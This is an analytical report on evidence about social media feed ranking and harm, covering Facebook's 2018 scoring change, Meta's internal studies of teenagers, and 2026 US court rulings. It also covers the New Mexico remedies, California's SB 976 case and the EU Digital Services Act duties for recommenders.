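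Her argument is strongest for matters of taste, where only the user knows the right answer. It is weaker for children and for anyone whose feed reinforces a compulsion, because they would have to recognise the problem and act on it while the feed kept showing them material they found hard to resist. A platform can spare them that effort by limiting such material by default and letting people ask for more.

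User controls also don't protect people who are harmed by what other users see. Someone who enjoys posts calling for attacks on asylum-seekers has no reason to press "Not interested", and asylum-seekers can't change what that person's feed shows. Only the platform can reduce that exposure, by removing posts, making them ineligible for recommendation or demoting them, and it will wrongly restrict some harmless posts when it does.

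## Company documents and court cases: what platforms knew and what has been decided

Internal documents can contain the results of A/B tests on a platform's whole audience, which outsiders cannot run. They can also show which changes a company tested and then rejected, which outsiders rarely learn, and the reasons staff gave for their choices. These documents become public when an employee leaks them or a company has to hand them over in a lawsuit, so someone has usually selected them to support a case. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages before she left in 2021 to show that the company was neglecting harm. A plaintiff's lawyers pick the pages that help their client. An alarming slide may record one employee's opinion, or a result that a later study overturned. Companies can respond with other documents, which they also select to support their case.

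### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over videos and articles that people watched or read passively. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. The company also had another motive, according to the documents Haugen leaked, which The Wall Street Journal reported on in September 2021. Comments and other interactions had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the app.

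Facebook measured its success with points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a substantial comment 30 points. These were then multiplied by factors that depended on how the two people were connected. The table applies the basic points to two invented posts.

| Response | Points each | Holiday photograph | Political accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 | 30 |
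| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Substantial comments | 30 | 3 | 20 |
| Total points | | 240 | 830 |

The accusation gets fewer responses than the photograph (90 compared with 113) but more than three times as many points. A hostile comment earned the same number of points as a friendly one.

Facebook's own researchers warned that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on political posts and news, and that false, toxic and violent material was especially common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had made their posts more negative in response. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. The figure is self-reported, but it describes creators adapting to a ranking, which a platform's small tests would miss.

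The company changed the weights several times. It counted an "angry" reaction as five likes from 2017, four from 2018 and zero from September 2020, according to The Washington Post's reporting on the same documents. Its data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. After the cut to zero, they measured its effect, which no outsider could have done, and found that people saw less misinformation and graphic violence and used Facebook as much as before.

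Staff also proposed removing the extra score for posts that Facebook expected to spread through long chains of reshares. In 2020, Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. A manager, paraphrasing Zuckerberg in a meeting note, wrote that he would not extend the change if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that political hostility in the United States had been growing for decades. In 2021 it gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, and in January 2025 it began recommending more political content again.

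The documents are good evidence that the 2018 ranking rewarded divisive posts and that staff knew it, but they do not show how much more hostile users became. The chronological-feed experiments of 2020 found no detectable effect on polarization. However, they began in late September, the month Facebook stopped rewarding anger, so they tested a milder ranking than the one its researchers had warned about.

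### Meta's research on teenagers

In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta study of what vulnerable teenagers see on Instagram. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using the app. Researchers then examined a sample of the posts each teenager had seen over three months.

| Share of posts seen | 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies | The other teenagers |
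|---|---|---|
| "Eating disorder adjacent" posts | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

A teenager who looked at 200 posts a day would see about 21 in the first category if they were in the first group, and about seven if they were in the second. Instagram's rules generally allowed these posts, which included displays of very thin bodies and judgments about people's figures. Meta's existing filters, which it designed to find rule violations, missed 98.5% of the material its researchers thought might be unsuitable for teenagers.

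Unlike the outside audits of teen accounts, this study matched real teenagers' feelings to their real feeds. But Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell which way the effect ran. Posts about thin bodies may make teenagers feel worse, teenagers who already feel bad may linger on such posts and so get more of them, or both may happen in a feedback loop. To separate these, Meta would have to reduce such posts for a random half of the vulnerable group and ask everyone again how they feel. A Meta spokesman said the study showed the company's commitment to improving its products, and that Meta had since halved the amount of age-inappropriate content teenagers saw.

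An earlier Meta project was an experiment, though not specifically on teenagers. Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, a 2020 study with the survey company Nielsen. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta stopped the project and said the method was flawed because people's answers may have reflected what they had heard about social media in the news. That is a reasonable concern, since participants knew they had given up Facebook. The plaintiffs allege that Meta buried the result. Even if the result is sound, the study tested giving up Facebook as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications or contact with friends.

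New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta brought out further documents. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court cites them in his 6 August order, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

| Internal document | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Tests of Instagram's suggestions, June 2019 | Teenagers were 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" |
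| "Teen Fundamentals", May 2020 | Fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions and less time spent |
| Staff chat, October 2020 | The feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of connections between adults and minors that broke the rules |
| "Late Night Use", August 2022 | In one week, 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and 7.4% used it when they should probably have been asleep |
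| "Youth Well-being", June 2023 | Engagement has an especially strong influence on ranking for teenagers, who also have worse safety experiences than adults |

The 2019 figure is alarming, but the order gives no comparable figure for other adults. If teenagers made up 5% of the accounts Instagram suggested to those adults, the system was steering groomers towards children. If they made up 25%, it was suggesting teenagers to groomers about as often as to other adults, which would still be dangerous but would need a different remedy. However, in the same tests, Instagram recommended similar accounts to people who followed minors' accounts and showed them photographs of teenagers in Explore.

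The 2023 document relates most closely to the scoring formula, though the order doesn't give any weights. The figures on late-night use came from an exhibit listed as Meta's own, so the plaintiffs did not select all of this evidence. These figures measure how common a problem was but don't show what caused it.

### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

American platforms have long relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which they are generally not liable for what other people post. Plaintiffs have tried to avoid it by suing over the apps' design and what companies said about the apps.

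A 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, or KGM, brought the Los Angeles case, saying she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. In March 2026, a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and the companies repeatedly objected when questions came close to content. It is therefore hard to tell from the verdict whether the jury would have blamed the ranking alone. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

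The New Mexico jury, which reached its verdict a day earlier, instead decided claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* lists false statements about children's safety and enabling child sexual exploitation among those claims. ABC News describes the verdict more broadly, as a finding that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. The judge told jurors to count violations by deciding how many people under 18 had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The jury found 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million. The number of violations therefore doesn't measure how many young people became ill.

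Biedscheid then decided, without a jury, that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or its schools. His August order requires Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment, and to change its apps for five years. The fund and the jury's penalty total $942 million, according to the New Mexico Legislature's briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

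New Mexico won a third, much larger sum in October, in a separate case about what Meta had told Facebook users. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, report that jurors found 26 of 29 statements misleading, on matters such as who could see people's data and how Meta dealt with hate speech and misinformation. The jury multiplied the misleading statements by their potential audience and counted more than 43 million violations, or about 1.7 million per statement, in a state with 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020. At $5,000 per violation, the penalty could have exceeded $219 billion, but the judge set it at $25 billion. Legal scholars told Knauth and Novak Jones that Meta could challenge the counting of people who may never have seen the statements.

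| Case | Decision in 2026 | What it was about | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley v. Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | March: $3 million, plus $3 million in punitive damages | Negligence, with a focus on interface design | Judge refused a new trial in June; Meta appealed in July; YouTube said it would |
| New Mexico, child safety, jury | March: $375 million | Unfair practices and misleading safety claims | Meta said it would appeal |
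| New Mexico, child safety, judge | August: $567 million and changes to the apps | Public nuisance | Meta said it would appeal |
| New Mexico, data and moderation | October: $25 billion | Misleading statements | Appeal expected |

Many more trials may follow. On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected an attempt by Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok to use Section 230 to stop thousands of similar suits, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*.

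### What the New Mexico order requires of the feed

Biedscheid found that autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts, notifications and personalised recommendations together encourage compulsive use among teenagers. He also found that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops and rabbit holes. But he ordered changes to only some of these features.

| Part of the app | What Meta must do for users under 18 in New Mexico |
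|---|---|
| Ranking of posts and videos | Nothing |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | Nothing |
| Suggested accounts | Never recommend a minor's account to an adult who is not already connected to it |
| Push notifications | Stop them from 10 pm to 7 am, and from 8 am to 3 pm on school days, apart from messages from connections and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hide them unless a parent agrees to show them |
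| Time | Limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram |
| Warnings | Show a weekly banner linking to safety information, and daily advice during a new user's first 30 days |

The time limit comes to three hours a day. Meta's data showed that the top 1% of teenage Facebook users in the state spent at least 290 minutes a day there, so they would have to cut their use by more than a third. A teenager who watches dieting videos for two hours a day would not reach the limit, and the order would not change which videos the feed selects. The daily advice for new users can cover rabbit holes and how to reset the algorithm, but users would still have to get out of a rabbit hole themselves.

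The judge declined to order changes to the ranking because he found the state's requests vague and thought they would interfere too much with Meta's business. He also thought they would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment, the part of the American constitution that protects free speech. He was reluctant to restrict features that Meta's competitors could keep, and thought legislators should make industry-wide rules.

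The state had evidence that Meta could rank content differently. Narayanan, who testified as an expert on algorithms, said that Meta could optimise more directly for safety and well-being, ask users more often what they value, and measure results over longer periods. But a court needs a requirement it can check. An order to "optimise for well-being" would leave Meta to define well-being, whereas anyone can check whether Meta sends notifications at midnight.

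Biedscheid wrote that he was granting no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms, but the rule on suggested accounts limits what a recommender may choose, much like the eligibility rules that platforms already apply to themselves. It is the only part of his order that restricts selection itself. He considered algorithmic connections between adults and adolescents the most significant source of sexual exploitation on the apps.

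The requirements apply only in New Mexico. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that Meta had no deadline to introduce the new features. But the order sets some deadlines, such as 30 days for discussing abuse reports with the national centre that receives them. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

Meta must also keep the research tools that give outsiders access to its data, which could help answer the questions the trial left open. University oversight boards, not Meta, will decide which researchers qualify.

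### Why liability is not proof of a general effect

The Los Angeles jury decided whether two companies had contributed to one woman's difficulties. Its verdict against them does not establish how many other people the same features would harm, and a verdict for the companies would not have ruled out harm to others. A civil jury also needs to find only that a claim is more likely true than not.

In New Mexico, the judge did consider a whole population. His main statistical evidence came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science, who analysed a 2023 state survey of young people. Ward estimated that 21% of those aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. This is an attributable fraction, for which the standard formula is:

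attributable fraction = p × (R − 1)/(1 + p × (R − 1))

Here p is the share of people exposed, and R is their risk divided by the risk of people who were not exposed. If 80% of teenagers are exposed and their risk is 1.33 times that of the others, the formula gives about 21%. But that figure is right only if exposure causes all of the extra risk. If half of the extra risk arose because unhappy teenagers use social media more, R would be about 1.165 and the true fraction about 12%.

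Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey and reviewed studies with stronger designs. Meta's experts replied that research had not definitively established that social media causes mental illness. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the surveys, studies, internal documents and testimony from doctors and teachers together. That may be the right way to decide a case, because a court has to rule on the evidence available, but it does not make the 21% as reliable as a result from a randomised experiment.

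The estimate also compares social media with no social media. It covers every platform, including YouTube and TikTok, which American teenagers use more than Instagram. It does not compare one ranking with another, so even if it is accurate, the harm could come from lost sleep, bullying or strangers' messages rather than the order of posts.

Under New Mexico law, something can be a cause of harm even if it acts in combination with other causes. The judge also drew on the rule that defendants must take people as they find them, so Meta could not escape responsibility because poverty or violence had already made some children vulnerable. These principles determine liability, and they did not require the judge to separate the effect of a feed from the effects of poverty and violence, as a researcher estimating the feed's average effect would have to.

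### Whether personalised ranking is protected speech

California has gone further than the New Mexico judge would. Its law SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", which are personalised from their past behaviour, without a parent's verified consent. It also limits such feeds to one hour a day by default. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked federal judge Edward Davila to block these parts of the law, arguing that they violate free speech. He refused on 5 August 2026.

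Both sides relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case. The court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to allow as protected expression, like an editor's choices. But it did not decide whether that protection covers a feed that gives people only what their behaviour suggests they will like. Davila decided that such a feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Davila thought a ban on self-harm posts expresses a value, while recommending cat videos because a model predicts that someone will watch them does not.

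Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that deciding what will interest someone is a judgment, and that publishers and shops make such judgments all the time. He also warns that people who dislike these companies may regret the precedent. His comparison fits an editor who chooses stories for a known audience better than it fits a model that ranks millions of posts no employee has read, although people do choose what the model is for.

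A feed is based on users' behaviour, which can differ from their interests, and the platform decides which behaviour counts when it sets the scoring weights. Describing a feed as a mirror of users' interests is therefore misleading.

Moderation and personalisation are also hard to separate in practice. When Instagram demotes a post that probably breaks its rules, it changes the same score that includes its predictions about the viewer. Davila would protect the judgment about the rules but not the predictions, yet a feed's final order combines them. This could help the companies, because more human judgment goes into a feed than the comparison to a mirror suggests. It also makes it harder for them to present the results as simply what users wanted.

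Within a week, the companies tried again to block the law. Meta said it would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that Davila refused a second time to block the law while the case continues. He has found that the companies are unlikely to win, but he has not made a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

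Other courts have ruled differently. In 2024, a federal appeals court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended her a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. Biedscheid cited that case when he allowed New Mexico's claim. Davila takes the opposite view, that a personalised feed is not expression, but this also leaves the companies with less protection.

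A New York case involved both arguments. In May 2022, a white supremacist murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google and other companies, alleging that their apps had addicted the killer and fed him racist material. In July 2025, an intermediate appeals court voted three to two to dismiss those claims. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protects recommending a post if that counts as publishing someone else's words, and that the First Amendment protects it if it counts as the platform's own speech. The dissenting judges saw the claims as about a dangerous product. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, then decided the case in November 2026.

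Under the majority's reasoning, almost no lawsuit over a recommendation could succeed. Davila's ruling would remove the second protection but might strengthen the first, because a feed that expresses no message of the company's own looks more like a channel for other people's posts.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has legislated rules for recommenders, as Biedscheid thought American legislators should. The first duty in this table applies to all but the smallest online platforms. The others apply to very large ones, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

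| Article of the Digital Services Act | Duty |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main criteria a recommender uses and why some matter more than others, and make any choice of ranking easy to reach |
| 34 | Assess the risks from the service's design, including its recommenders, at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as testing and changing the recommender |
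| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling |
| 40 | Give regulators data and explain how algorithms work on request, and give approved researchers data for studying these risks |

Article 27 does not oblige a company to publish its scoring weights. Article 38 gives people an alternative to the personalised feed, but not necessarily a better one. A chronological feed would satisfy Article 38, but in Meta's 2020 experiment such a feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources.

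Articles 34 and 35 matter most for harm. Under them, the Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess a risk properly or to do enough about it. It doesn't have to show that TikTok made a particular child ill, whereas Kaley's lawyers had to show that Meta and YouTube had harmed her. Such a failure is easier to prove, so a finding against a company is weaker evidence that its feed has caused harm.

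The Commission's preliminary findings cover both the interface and the ranking. In February 2026, it said that TikTok had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and that people could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders. It suggested changes including turning off infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender. The July findings against Meta concern the interface. The November findings against TikTok deal most directly with selection because they concern rabbit holes, which depend on the videos the system picks.

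Companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. That decision can include a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A company can instead offer binding commitments, and the public may then never learn whether the Commission could have proved its case.

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. In December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Article 40 also lets approved researchers request non-public data, and regulators can ask about the models and settings that X left out of its published code. With non-public data, researchers could repeat Meta's study of 1,149 teenagers on a larger group and follow them long enough to see whether the low mood or the dieting posts came first.
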